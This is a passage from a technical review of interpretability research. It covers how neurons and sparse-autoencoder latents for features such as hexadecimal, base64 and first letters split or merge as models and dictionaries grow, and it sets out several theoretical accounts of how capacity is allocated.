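Co-activation is also not enough to tell superposition from a feature that combines several simpler ones. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. They suggest that a model could represent living female soccer players by combining these with a neuron for soccer players. All three neurons would fire together on such a player, and each would also fire on other people. In probing results, this would look like superposition, although each neuron has a clear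 meaning. A model might similarly represent colour codes in web pages by combining a neuron for hexadecimal with one for stylesheets.

Neurons that look like the products of a split can also be misleading. The athlete neurons mentioned earlier responded to text about each sport in general, not just to athletes' names, and the apparent ice hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada.

For future work, Gurnee and colleagues propose testing splitting more directly by predicting a general neuron's activation from the sum of a few more specific ones. In the hexadecimal example, if neurons are simply on or off and hexadecimal is rare, the small model's neuron has a correlation of about 0.25 with each of the 16 new neurons and 1 with their sum. If the larger model had lost the feature, no such sum would have a correlation close to 1 with the small model's neuron.

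### Dead neurons and token detectors in OPT

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) counted several kinds of neuron in models from Meta's OPT series with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They did not start from a list of features. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron's activation is often exactly zero, and they recorded only whether each neuron was active.

A dead neuron is one that was never active on a varied sample of more than 20 million tokens, including code, encyclopedia articles and legal text. Larger models have more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons fire less often. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the 36,864 neurons are dead. That leaves at most about 11,000 active neurons, fewer than the total in a layer of Pythia-6.9B. Dead neurons are common only in the first half of the network. A neuron that seems dead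 could respond to something too rare to appear in the sample, such as an unusual script or encoding.

Many of the active neurons in the first half of the network respond to particular tokens. Voita and colleagues count a neuron as a token detector if one to five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations and it fires on at least 95% of the occurrences of each. These tokens are usually variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". Larger models have more token detectors, but even the largest has only 5,351, about 0.2% of its 2.4 million neurons.

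If broad neurons split into narrow ones, the number of token detectors should increase. But a larger model could also gain detectors for words that had no neuron in the small model, and Voita and colleagues do not match neurons between sizes. Their criterion also excludes the kind of neuron Elhage and colleagues described. A neuron for "3" in hexadecimal doesn't fire when "3" appears in a date or a price, so it falls short of the required 95% of occurrences of "3".

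Voita and colleagues also counted neurons that detect sequences of three tokens and so take some context into account. The number of sequences these neurons cover jumps at 30 billion parameters. However, they only counted neurons that cover at most 50 sequences. A "3" can follow 256 different pairs of hexadecimal characters, so a neuron for "3" in hexadecimal would probably not qualify here either.

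For more than 80% of the token detectors, the vector the neuron writes lowers the score of the token that activated it. For example, a neuron that fires on "weather" raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" and lowers the scores of "weather" and "Weather". The residual stream mostly describes the current token at the first layer and has to describe the next one by the last layer. Voita and colleagues take this suppression as evidence that the model actively removes information about the current token, as well as adding information about what may follow.

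The base64 neuron in the one-layer model instead raises the scores of the same family of tokens that activates it. The difference may come from the text, since the word after "weather" is rarely "weather" again, but the token after a base64 fragment is usually another base64 fragment. A neuron for a single base64 fragment could do both, lowering that fragment's score and raising the scores of the rest of the family.

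The detectors in different layers mostly respond to different tokens. In the largest model, no layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together cover more than 10,000. Probes that use one layer at a time, like those of Gurnee and colleagues, can therefore miss some of a feature's neurons. If the 16 hexadecimal neurons in the earlier example were spread evenly over four layers, the best probe in any one layer would find only four of them and have an F1 of 0.40. One could then mistake a clean split for a partial loss of the feature.

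The 350-million-parameter OPT model does not fit the trend. It has no dead neurons, and its neurons do not respond to small sets of tokens as they do in the other models. Voita and colleagues think this is because its LayerNorm comes after the attention and MLP layers, while in the other models it comes before them. If so, a small difference in design can affect this kind of neuron more than a severalfold difference in size.

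### Position neurons that larger models lack

Voita and colleagues also found neurons that respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the token is. They identified these neurons by measuring how much a token's position reveals about whether a neuron is active, using three very different kinds of text. Some of these neurons oscillate, switching on and off several times along the text. The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model has ten strongly oscillating neurons with similar patterns, each shifted relative to the others. Together they cover all 2,048 positions, and none is redundant.

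Oscillating neurons are the most common type of position neuron in the models below 6.7 billion parameters, but the larger models have none. They still have neurons that depend on position in simpler ways, such as firing only after a certain position. Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on exact positions and more on something more meaningful.

Unlike the hexadecimal neuron, these neurons do not seem to split into more specific ones. The larger models appear to handle position differently, although Voita and colleagues did not test how well each model can recover exact positions. The number of training steps could also affect whether a model has such neurons. When Voita and colleagues trained their own 125-million-parameter models, oscillating neurons appeared after 300,000 steps but not after 50,000 or 150,000.

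### Newer models

OPT dates from 2022, and later studies support some of these findings better than others. *Aurora* (2026), a paper about a training algorithm, reports many dead neurons in the early layers of a newer model called Rnj-1, but fewer than 0.1% in each layer beyond layer ten. Here "dead" means that a neuron receives almost no training signal, which is a different criterion from never being active. In one comparison, 99.7% of the dead neurons were dead on every dataset tested, which makes it less likely that they respond only to a rare kind of text.

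A similar pattern appears in Mamba, a type of language model that is not a transformer. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that inactive parts of the network become rarer with depth. In larger Mamba models, token detectors build up mainly in the middle layers, while in smaller models their number levels off earlier.

The trend with size is less certain. *Sharing Matters* (2024) compared four BLOOMZ models with 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters on a language-understanding task and found no clear difference in their activation patterns. The largest model did have more inactive neurons, but they were in its upper layers, whereas OPT's dead neurons are in the lower half. The BLOOMZ models also span a much narrower range of sizes than the OPT models.

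The finding that neurons suppress their own triggers may not carry over to newer models. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied 12 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, Mistral and Yi families. These models use gated activation functions, which give each neuron two vectors of input weights, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$. With the common version SwiGLU, and leaving out constants, the activation is

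$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x) \times (w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the rescaled residual stream and Swish is a smoothed version of ReLU. A neuron of this kind can check for two patterns at once, and its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

Gerstner and Schütze compared the direction of $w_{\text{in}}$ with the direction of the vector the neuron writes. The neuron tends to strengthen what it detects if the two are similar and to remove it if they are opposite. In all 12 models, strengthening is more common in the early-middle layers and removal in the last few. In OPT, by contrast, the detectors that suppress their triggers are in the first half of the network.

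Gerstner and Schütze conclude that the OPT result may not generalise to gated models, but they point out that they compared the weights of every neuron, while Voita and colleagues looked only at token detectors. If token detectors are as rare in the newer models as in the largest OPT model, all of them could suppress their triggers without affecting the overall pattern.

In the largest recent study of neurons and model size, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) examined which neurons recur in independently trained models. They compared pairs of similarly sized models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They ran the same text through both models in a pair and computed the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. They call two neurons Rosetta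 neurons if each is the other's best match.

They also compared pairs of Pythia models that have the same size and training data but different random starting weights:

| Pythia model | Neurons | Rosetta neurons | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 517 | 17% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 778 | 13% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 9% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5% |

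The number of Rosetta neurons grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 0.68, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the number of matches by about 1.6. In the larger models, the powers were similar, between about 0.5 and 0.7. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the text positions in one model of each pair, only about 20 to 100 matches remained at any size, so the matches are not just a product of having many neurons to compare.

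Rosetta neurons also become more specialised. As Pythia models grow, more of the text that most strongly activates these neurons comes from code and mathematics, even though every model had the same training data. The neurons' output weights become more concentrated on a few tokens. Both trends fit the idea that larger models have narrower neurons. However, the study pairs models of similar size, so it does not show whether a broad neuron in a small model split into several in a larger one. Hexadecimal and base64 strings often appear in code, but code is too broad a category to show whether any Rosetta neurons are specific to them.

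Larger models can also have a single neuron for a fairly broad family. Dravid and colleagues found a Rosetta neuron for JavaScript in Pythia-6.9B and used it to pick out JavaScript from a collection of functions in several programming languages. They ranked the functions by the neuron's activation and kept the highest-scoring ones, up to the total length of the JavaScript in the collection. This selection had an F1 of 0.98. Another neuron that fires on JavaScript, but is not a Rosetta neuron, scored 0.09, barely better than a random selection's 0.06. Because the ranking scores whole functions, the Rosetta neuron could score this well even if it fired on only some of the JavaScript tokens in each.

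## Why would a larger model divide a neuron's job?

There is no agreed explanation for why a larger model might have neurons for particular hexadecimal characters where a small model has one neuron for hexadecimal text. Several accounts describe how a network shares a limited number of neurons among many features. Most have implications for the hexadecimal neuron, though none was developed to explain it.

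### When one neuron covers several features

The small example from Bricken and colleagues had one on/off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each with its own next token. The loss was lower when the neuron fired on both A and B (0.69) than when it fired on A alone (0.82). In general, such a neuron lowers the average loss by the entropy of its signal, which for a neuron that is on a fraction $q$ of the time is

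$$H(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

A neuron's entropy is highest when it is on half the time, so grouping features helps when each one is rare. If A made up 70% of the text and the others 10% each, a neuron for A alone would give a loss of 0.33, and a neuron for both A and B would give a loss of 0.44. A common enough feature therefore gets its own neuron even when the model has only one neuron.

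The same arithmetic extends to larger layers if exactly one neuron is on at a time. Suppose that the 16 hexadecimal characters are equally common, that each has its own next token, and that $k$ neurons divide them evenly. Each neuron covers $16/k$ characters, so the loss is $\ln(16/k)$, which is 2.77 with one neuron, 1.39 with four, and 0 with sixteen. Here a larger layer divides the family because every division improves the predictions.

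The argument depends on both assumptions. If all 16 characters had the same distribution of next tokens, one neuron would be as useful as 16 for predicting the next token. In most models, many neurons are active at once, which allows other solutions.

### Codes that combine neurons

Two on/off neurons can distinguish all four features if the model uses their combinations:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
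|---|---|---|
| A | on | on |
| B | on | off |
| C | off | on |
| D | off | off |

This code has a loss of 0. If the two neurons were instead dedicated to A and B, the model could not distinguish C from D, and the loss would be $\tfrac12 \ln 2 \approx 0.35$. Adding a third neuron, for C, would bring the loss to 0, since D would then be indicated by all three neurons being inactive. With three neurons, dedicated neurons and combinations do equally well, so the extra capacity allows the model to use dedicated neurons without a higher loss but does not require it to.

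*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, describes drawbacks of codes like this one. They cannot represent two items at once. If B and C were both present, both neurons would be on, which is the code for A. They also limit which sets of features a later neuron can pick out. For example, a neuron that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold $t$ cannot fire on A and D alone. To fire on D, when both inputs are off, it needs $t < 0$. To stay silent on B and C, it needs each weight to be at most $t$. The two weights then add up to less than $t$, so the neuron stays silent on A too. With one dedicated neuron per feature, a later neuron can pick out any set of features. This could favour dedicated neurons in deep models, where later layers use what earlier ones detect.

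Tokens avoid the problem of two items occurring at once, because each position holds exactly one token. Four on/off neurons are therefore enough to distinguish 16 hexadecimal characters. Gurnee and colleagues make the same point about sequences of tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, but only one pair can end at any position, so a model can represent very many sequences with overlapping combinations of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues believe that recognising token sequences in this way is one of the main functions of early layers.

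A model could also combine a neuron for hexadecimal text with a neuron for "3" in any text. Olah calls this composition. For 10 kinds of text and 1,000 tokens, composition takes 1,010 neurons, while a separate neuron for each combination takes 10,000. *Softmax Linear Units* nevertheless reports neurons for specific combinations, such as "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. One possible reason is that neurons add their effects together, and adding what follows "die" in general to what is common in German does not accurately predict what follows "die" in German.

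### How features share capacity

In a separate paper, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. The network computes

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b),$$

where $x$ lists the strengths of the features and each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature. The loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. A feature can end up with its own dimension, share dimensions with others, or have no representation at all.

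The simplest case has two equally important features and one dimension. Each feature is active with probability $p$, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the network drops one feature and $b$ is zero, the expected loss is $p/3$. The network can instead store the two features in opposite directions. When only one is active, ReLU removes the negative signal it produces in the other's output, so there is no error. When both are active, they partly cancel, which gives an expected loss of $p^2/3$ if the features are independent. With $p = 0.05$, the expected loss is about 0.017 if the network drops one feature and about 0.0008 if it stores both. If the features never occur together, storing both gives no loss.

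Elhage and colleagues found that mutually exclusive features tend to be represented in opposite directions. Features that occur together tend to get separate dimensions, but if there are too few dimensions, the network merges the features and represents only their average. For example, "this token is hexadecimal" and "the previous token was hexadecimal" usually occur together, so a small model might merge them and a larger one might separate them. Unlike neurons split by character, the two resulting neurons would usually be active at the same time.

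These networks only store features. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied neurons that also compute something, in a network that has to output a weighted sum of squared features. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

A feature's capacity is 1 if its direction is at right angles to all others, ½ if it and one other feature point in opposite directions, and 0 if it isn't represented. The capacities add up to at most the number of neurons. At the lowest loss, a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. Features for which it would reduce the loss more have a capacity of 1, and those for which it would reduce the loss less have a capacity of 0.

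For their network, the best allocation is

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\,\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3},$$

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. Here $v_i$ is the feature's importance, $k$ is larger for rarer features, and $\lambda$ is whatever makes the capacities add up to the number of neurons. The table applies this to five features that are each active on one input in 13, with a fixed size and random sign, which gives $k = 13$. One has importance 1, two have importance 0.5, and two have importance 0.25.

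| Neurons | Capacity at importance 1 | Capacity at importance 0.5 (each of two) | Capacity at importance 0.25 (each of two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All five features share the gain from the second neuron, and the two least important are represented for the first time, in superposition. A model can therefore represent a feature well before that feature has its own dimension. Even a feature with a capacity of 1 may not have a dedicated neuron, because its direction can span several neurons.

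Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied the storage network with many more features. Their main experiment used 10,000, of which about 50 were active at a time. In narrow networks, some features had clear representations and others had almost none, even though all were equally common and important. Above a critical width, the network represented every feature. When some features were more common than others, the network represented the common ones first as width increased, and gave them more space. By analogy, a medium-sized model might represent some hexadecimal characters but not others that are just as common. But the features in this experiment were independent, whereas hexadecimal characters exclude one another.

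Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested the effect of deliberately dividing neurons. They trained a network with 8 neurons to recognise whether any of 8 groups of four inputs was fully on. They then replaced each neuron with two, divided its input weights between them, and removed some small weights to keep the number of nonzero parameters the same. After further training, accuracy was 78.7% for the original network, 99.4% for a divided network that kept all the inputs from a group in the same neuron, and 88.7% for one divided at random. More neurons therefore reduced interference even without more parameters. However, the groups were unrelated, so the experiment separated features that had shared neurons rather than refining one family into its members. The networks were also small and had no attention, and the later experiments were on images.

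### Rarer skills come later

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that what a network learns comes in separate units, which they call quanta. A quantum could be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill, and the network either has it or does not. The model assumes that networks learn the most useful quanta first and that prediction uses the $k$-th quantum with probability

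$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

If every quantum takes $C$ parameters, a network with $N$ parameters learns about $N/C$ quanta, and the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. Michaud and colleagues measured $\alpha \approx 0.083$ in the Pythia models, so doubling $N$ lowers this part of the loss by about 6%.

Suppose that detecting hexadecimal text is one quantum and that detecting "3" within it is another, used one sixteenth as often. With $\alpha = 0.083$, the second quantum's position in the order is about $16^{1/1.083} \approx 13$ times the first's, so a model would need about 13 times as many parameters to learn the second as to learn the first. This assumes that both detectors help equally whenever the model uses them, which overstates how much the detector for "3" helps.

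Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks of different frequencies. Networks learned each subtask abruptly above a certain size, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. In Pythia, the loss on some tokens also dropped at one particular size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. This could mean that most predictions rely on many quanta, or that learning is more gradual than Michaud and colleagues assumed.

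The quantization model also predicts learning times. If the number of training steps needed is proportional to $1/p_k$, the detector for "3" takes 16 times as long to learn as the general one. This prediction is less reliable because, according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model can accurately predict how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

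### Which features get their own neuron?

A quantum could use one neuron or many, so the quantization model does not predict what single neurons look like. Dravid and colleagues propose a mathematical model that does, to explain the slow growth in the number of Rosetta neurons. It starts from an isolation score $s_r$ for each feature $r$, measured on the neuron that isolates the feature best. The score is the variance that the feature contributes to this neuron's activation, divided by the variance from everything else, including a fixed amount of noise. If hexadecimal text contributes 8 units of variance, other features 1 and noise 1, the score is 4. Two features cannot both score above 1 on the same neuron, because each would have to contribute more variance than the other.

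Features are ranked by importance, which falls with rank as $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. The model chooses the scores that achieve

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons and $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm comes from treating the neuron as a noisy measurement of the feature. Making a poor measurement cleaner helps more than making a good one cleaner by the same amount. The limit on the total follows from the noise and from an assumption that the average variance of a neuron's activation does not grow with the size of the network.

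At the best solution, a small increase in any positive score has the same value, which Dravid and colleagues call $\lambda$:

$$\frac{w_r}{1+s_r} = \lambda.$$

Let $r_0$ be the rank at which the score reaches zero, so that $w_{r_0} = \lambda$. Dividing one equation by the other gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r \le r_0,$$

and $s_r = 0$ for every less important feature. The cutoff $r_0$ has to use up the whole budget. Treating rank as continuous and taking $\beta = 2$,

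$$\kappa N = \int_1^{r_0}\left[\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^2 - 1\right]dr = (r_0 - 1)^2.$$

A cutoff at rank 100 corresponds to a budget of $99^2 = 9{,}801$. With four times as many neurons, the budget is $39{,}204 = 198^2$, and the cutoff moves to rank 199.

| Rank of feature | Isolation score with $N$ neurons | Isolation score with $4N$ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 395 |
| 50 | 3 | 14.8 |
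| 100 | 0 | 2.96 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 250 | 0 | 0 |

The feature at rank 10 already had a clean neuron, and its score rises fourfold. The feature at rank 150 was not isolated before and now scores 0.76. Because this is below 1, other signals still outweigh the feature even in its best neuron. Its score reaches 1 at about 4.5 times the original number of neurons. The network may still represent a feature that scores zero by spreading it across many neurons.

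Almost all of the new budget goes to features that were already isolated. Features ranked 1 to 100 receive about 99.7% of the increase, and those ranked 100 to 199 receive the rest. For general $\beta$, the cutoff grows roughly as $N^{1/\beta}$, so the number of well-isolated features grows more slowly than the number of neurons. The exponent of 0.68 that Dravid and colleagues measured in small Pythia models would correspond to a $\beta$ of about 1.5.

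This model treats features as separate entries in a fixed list and ignores correlations between them, so it does not describe a general neuron dividing into more specific ones. For example, the feature "3 in hexadecimal" never occurs without the feature "hexadecimal". If "hexadecimal" had rank 10 and "3 in hexadecimal" had rank 150, a larger network would have a cleaner general neuron and the beginnings of a more specific one. Dravid and colleagues also leave open whether ordinary training reaches this allocation.

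### Competition during training

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied how training leads to a similar ordering. In their simplest model, a network of width $N$ learns a mixture of tasks. The best network keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility, where a feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by its strength within that task.

Suppose prose has features with utilities of 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. Hexadecimal makes up 1% of the data and has a general feature of strength 3 and a more detailed one of strength 0.4, so their utilities are 0.03 and 0.004. The general feature appears at width 3 and the detailed one at width 6. If hexadecimal made up 3% of the data and the prose utilities stayed the same, the two would appear at widths 2 and 5, so more data of the right kind can partly substitute for a larger model.

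A small network may still begin to learn a rare feature whenever it trains on an example. Huang and colleagues found that updates from common tasks then overwrite this learning before the next example arrives. A large network has enough room for the common tasks, so they produce weaker updates and the rare feature can build up. To test this, the researchers withheld a rare task for many steps and then showed a larger batch of it, keeping its overall frequency the same. Longer gaps hurt narrow networks much more than wide ones.

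Huang and colleagues repeated the tests on language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text mixed with made-up tasks that involved comparing or adding numbers represented by arbitrary tokens. Only the larger models learned the rarest versions of these tasks. For the neurons most involved in the comparison task, they also measured how similar the updates from ordinary text were to the direction that would improve the task. In the 20-million-parameter model, the similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it was close to zero, so ordinary text hardly disturbed what these neurons had learned.

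The overwriting may matter less for hexadecimal than for rarer families. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so a family that made up one token in 100,000 would still appear about 20 times per step on average. Huang and colleagues present interference as one of several causes, along with limits on what small networks can represent and how efficiently they learn from data.

### What follows for a hexadecimal neuron?

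In all of these accounts, a more specific neuron has to improve predictions enough to justify the capacity it uses, and in random hexadecimal it improves them very little. Suppose that tokens are single characters. A general detector that recognises the format narrows 50,000 possible next tokens to 16, which saves up to 11.6 bits per token. Also knowing the current character saves nothing if the next one is random. There is a small exception if the tokenizer has a token for "89", which rules out "9" as the token after "8". A detector for "8" could then save about 0.09 bits on one hexadecimal token in 16, making it about 2,000 times less useful than the general detector. In the model of Dravid and colleagues with $\beta = 2$, this puts it about 45 times further down the ranking. If the general detector were at rank 10, the network in the table would need about 20 times as many neurons before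 it began to isolate the detector for "8".

Real hexadecimal is often not random, so knowing one character can help predict the next. In text stored as hexadecimal, such as 43 61 74 for "Cat", the first character for every English letter is between 4 and 7. Colour codes often repeat a character. Later layers could also use a character's identity in ways that next-token calculations leave out. The logit weights of the character neurons would still be worth checking, because if the neurons for "3" and "a" raised the same tokens by the same amounts, better direct predictions could not explain the split.

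The accounts differ more clearly on what happens to the general neuron:

| Account | General hexadecimal neuron | Neurons for single characters |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron active at a time | Gives way to neurons for smaller groups | Appear once there are enough neurons |
| Michaud and colleagues | The skill remains, in one neuron or many | The skills appear abruptly, in order of use |
| Dravid and colleagues | Remains and becomes cleaner | Become cleaner gradually |
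| Huang and colleagues | The feature remains while its utility is high enough | The features appear in smaller models if the data contain more hexadecimal |

Only the first row predicts that character-specific neurons replace the general one. A simple argument for this also applies to ordinary models. If 16 character neurons each raise the scores of all hexadecimal tokens as well as the particular ones that tend to follow, the general neuron adds nothing, and removing it leaves 16 neurons instead of 17. But this works only if every character has its own neuron. If only four do, the model still needs the general neuron for the other twelve.

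The report of the hexadecimal split does not mention whether a general neuron remained, so it cannot settle the matter. Probing found that smaller models represented capitals more sparsely than larger ones, which fits specialized neurons replacing a general one better than it fits a general neuron becoming steadily cleaner. A more direct test would be to train models of several sizes on the same text, vary only the share of hexadecimal, and measure the precision and recall of the best general neuron in each. If the frequency-based accounts are right, a small model trained on more hexadecimal should develop some of the same character detectors as a larger model trained on less.

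## Is the splitting in the model or in the dictionary?

Neuron splitting is a difference between a small model and a larger one, whereas feature splitting appears when researchers train a small SAE and a larger one on the same activations from a single model. Several narrower latents in the larger dictionary replace one latent in the smaller dictionary.

People who study larger models usually train larger dictionaries on them, so the effects of model size and dictionary size are easy to confuse. If a large model with a large dictionary has more base64 latents than a small model with a small dictionary, the cause could be the model, the dictionary, or both.

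### One base64 latent, then three, then many

Bricken and colleagues found a clear case of feature splitting in their one-layer model. Their 512-latent dictionary has one base64 latent, A/0/45, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The 4,096-latent dictionary has three, which together seem to cover the same tokens, and the 16,384-latent dictionary has many more. All three dictionaries describe the same 512 neurons in the same model, so the additional base64 latents cannot reflect a change in the model.

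Of the three latents, A/1/2357, the main base64 latent described earlier, fires mostly on letters, and A/1/2364 fires mostly on digits. They raise the scores of mostly the same tokens, but the digit latent raises the scores of digits much less.

Bricken and colleagues believe this comes from the tokenizer, which merges neighbouring digits into tokens such as "89", so one single-digit token cannot follow another, even when the encoded data is random. For a rough estimate, suppose that each pair of digits has its own token and every other token is a single character. Then only 54 of the 64 base64 characters can follow a single-digit token, which saves $\log_2(64/54) \approx 0.25$ bits.

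The third latent, A/1/1544, had no obvious rule at first. The clue was its particularly strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces. A space has the byte value 32, or 00100000 in binary. Regrouping the bits of three spaces into blocks of six gives 001000 000010 000000 100000, or 8, 2, 0 and 32, which stand for I, C, A and g. The researchers then decoded the passages that activated each latent most strongly. Of the three latents, only A/1/1544 had passages with stretches that decode to ASCII, the standard codes for English letters, digits and punctuation.

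This distinction is useful for prediction. Every ASCII byte begins with a 0, so 3 of the 24 bits in each group of four base64 characters are fixed. For example, the first character of a group can only be A to Z or a to f. A model that recognised encoded ASCII and kept track of its position in the group could save at least 3 bits per group, compared with treating the string as random.

Digits and letters are different tokens, so their activations would differ even if the model didn't use the difference. The logit weights are better evidence that the distinction belongs to the model. The SAE has no access to the model's output, yet the digit latent's logit weights differ in the way we would expect from the tokenizer. On this reading, the model already distinguished digits from letters, and the smallest dictionary merged them.

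Bricken and colleagues conjecture more generally that there is an idealised set of "true features" that a dictionary of unlimited size would find, and that smaller dictionaries summarise these features more coarsely. This fits the finding that the base64 latents from all three dictionaries have similar directions, as do the Arabic latents. The researchers think this is because features with similar effects on the output produce similar neuron activations.

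The finer latents can also make more specific predictions. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical text raises the scores of words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The dictionary with 16,384 latents has one for "the" in text about machine learning, which raises "dataset" and "classifier". But when Bricken and colleagues linked latents across dictionaries by the similarity of their activations, the links did not form a simple tree, because some of the finer latents came from merging coarser ones as well as from splitting them.

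### How common must a concept be to get a latent?

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model whose size is not public. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they did not fire on any of 10 million tokens, so the table also shows how many were alive.

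| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Alive | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

The San Francisco latents split much as the base64 ones do. Larger dictionaries also add latents for concepts that the smaller ones seem to lack. For example, the two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake latents near the San Francisco ones, but the smallest has nothing similar there.

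Templeton and colleagues checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had a latent, using 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Common concepts nearly always had one, and rare concepts usually did not. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

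Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, lists a base64 latent in layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. According to its description, the latent fires on long runs of base64 characters, such as those in PEM files, which store cryptographic keys and certificates as text. It is active on 0.013% of tokens, or about one in 7,700. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, a dictionary would need roughly 7,700 live latents to have an even chance of including it. If the latent split evenly into 64, one for each character, each would be active on about one token in 490,000, and the dictionary would need about half a million live latents for the same chance of including any given one. This is only a rough guide, because the rule was measured on single words in a different model.

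The Llama latent's logit weights also differ from those of the latents in the one-layer model. The tokens it raises most include "htmlentities" and "CreateMap", which have no clear connection to base64, and it raises them only slightly. The latent may still help to predict base64 through later layers, but researchers cannot check its description against its logit weights, which they could do in the one-layer model.

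A missing latent is weak evidence that the model lacks a feature. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. A model can also specify a concept by combining broader features, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City.

The SAEs and the model were also trained on very similar text. When a rare concept lacks a latent, it is therefore unclear whether the model represents the concept poorly or the SAE saw too few examples of it.

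### Latents with gaps

Some splits do not correspond to any division in the model. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues showed this in *A is for Absorption* (2024) with latents for the first letter of a word. They mostly used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for it.

In one of these SAEs, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on many words that start with S but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires on it instead. A linear probe still detects "starts with S" in the model's activations on "short", and the model can name the word's first letter, so the failure to mark "short" as starting with S is in the dictionary.

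The researchers then ablated each active latent and measured how much the model still favoured S over other letters. Ablating latent 1085, the latent for "short", had by far the largest effect. When they first removed the part of its direction that matched the probe, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect. The latent for "short" had therefore replaced the usual latent in indicating that the word starts with S. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

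The cause is the penalty that keeps most latents at zero. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular unit vectors, and both features have strength 1. An SAE could represent the word "short" with two latents, whose activations add up to 2, or with a single latent pointing halfway between the two directions, whose activation is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both options reproduce the model's activations exactly, but the second has a lower penalty. The second option works only if the "starts with S" latent is zero on "short".

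Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with a broader one, the latent for the broader feature stopped firing whenever the narrower feature was present.

The base64 latents have the same structure, since a digit in base64 is always also a piece of base64. A/1/2357 could therefore be a general base64 latent that doesn't fire on digits because the digit latent has absorbed that role, or it could be a proper letter latent. Bricken and colleagues did not test which it is. Either way, the 512-latent dictionary has a latent that fires on both letters and digits, so the fact that the larger dictionary lacks one does not show that the model has no general base64 feature.

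Chanin and colleagues do not consider all splitting a problem. In another SAE, they found one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for tokens starting with a lowercase l. Both are easy to find and interpret, and a probe that uses both recovers the whole category. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent looks correct on most examples.

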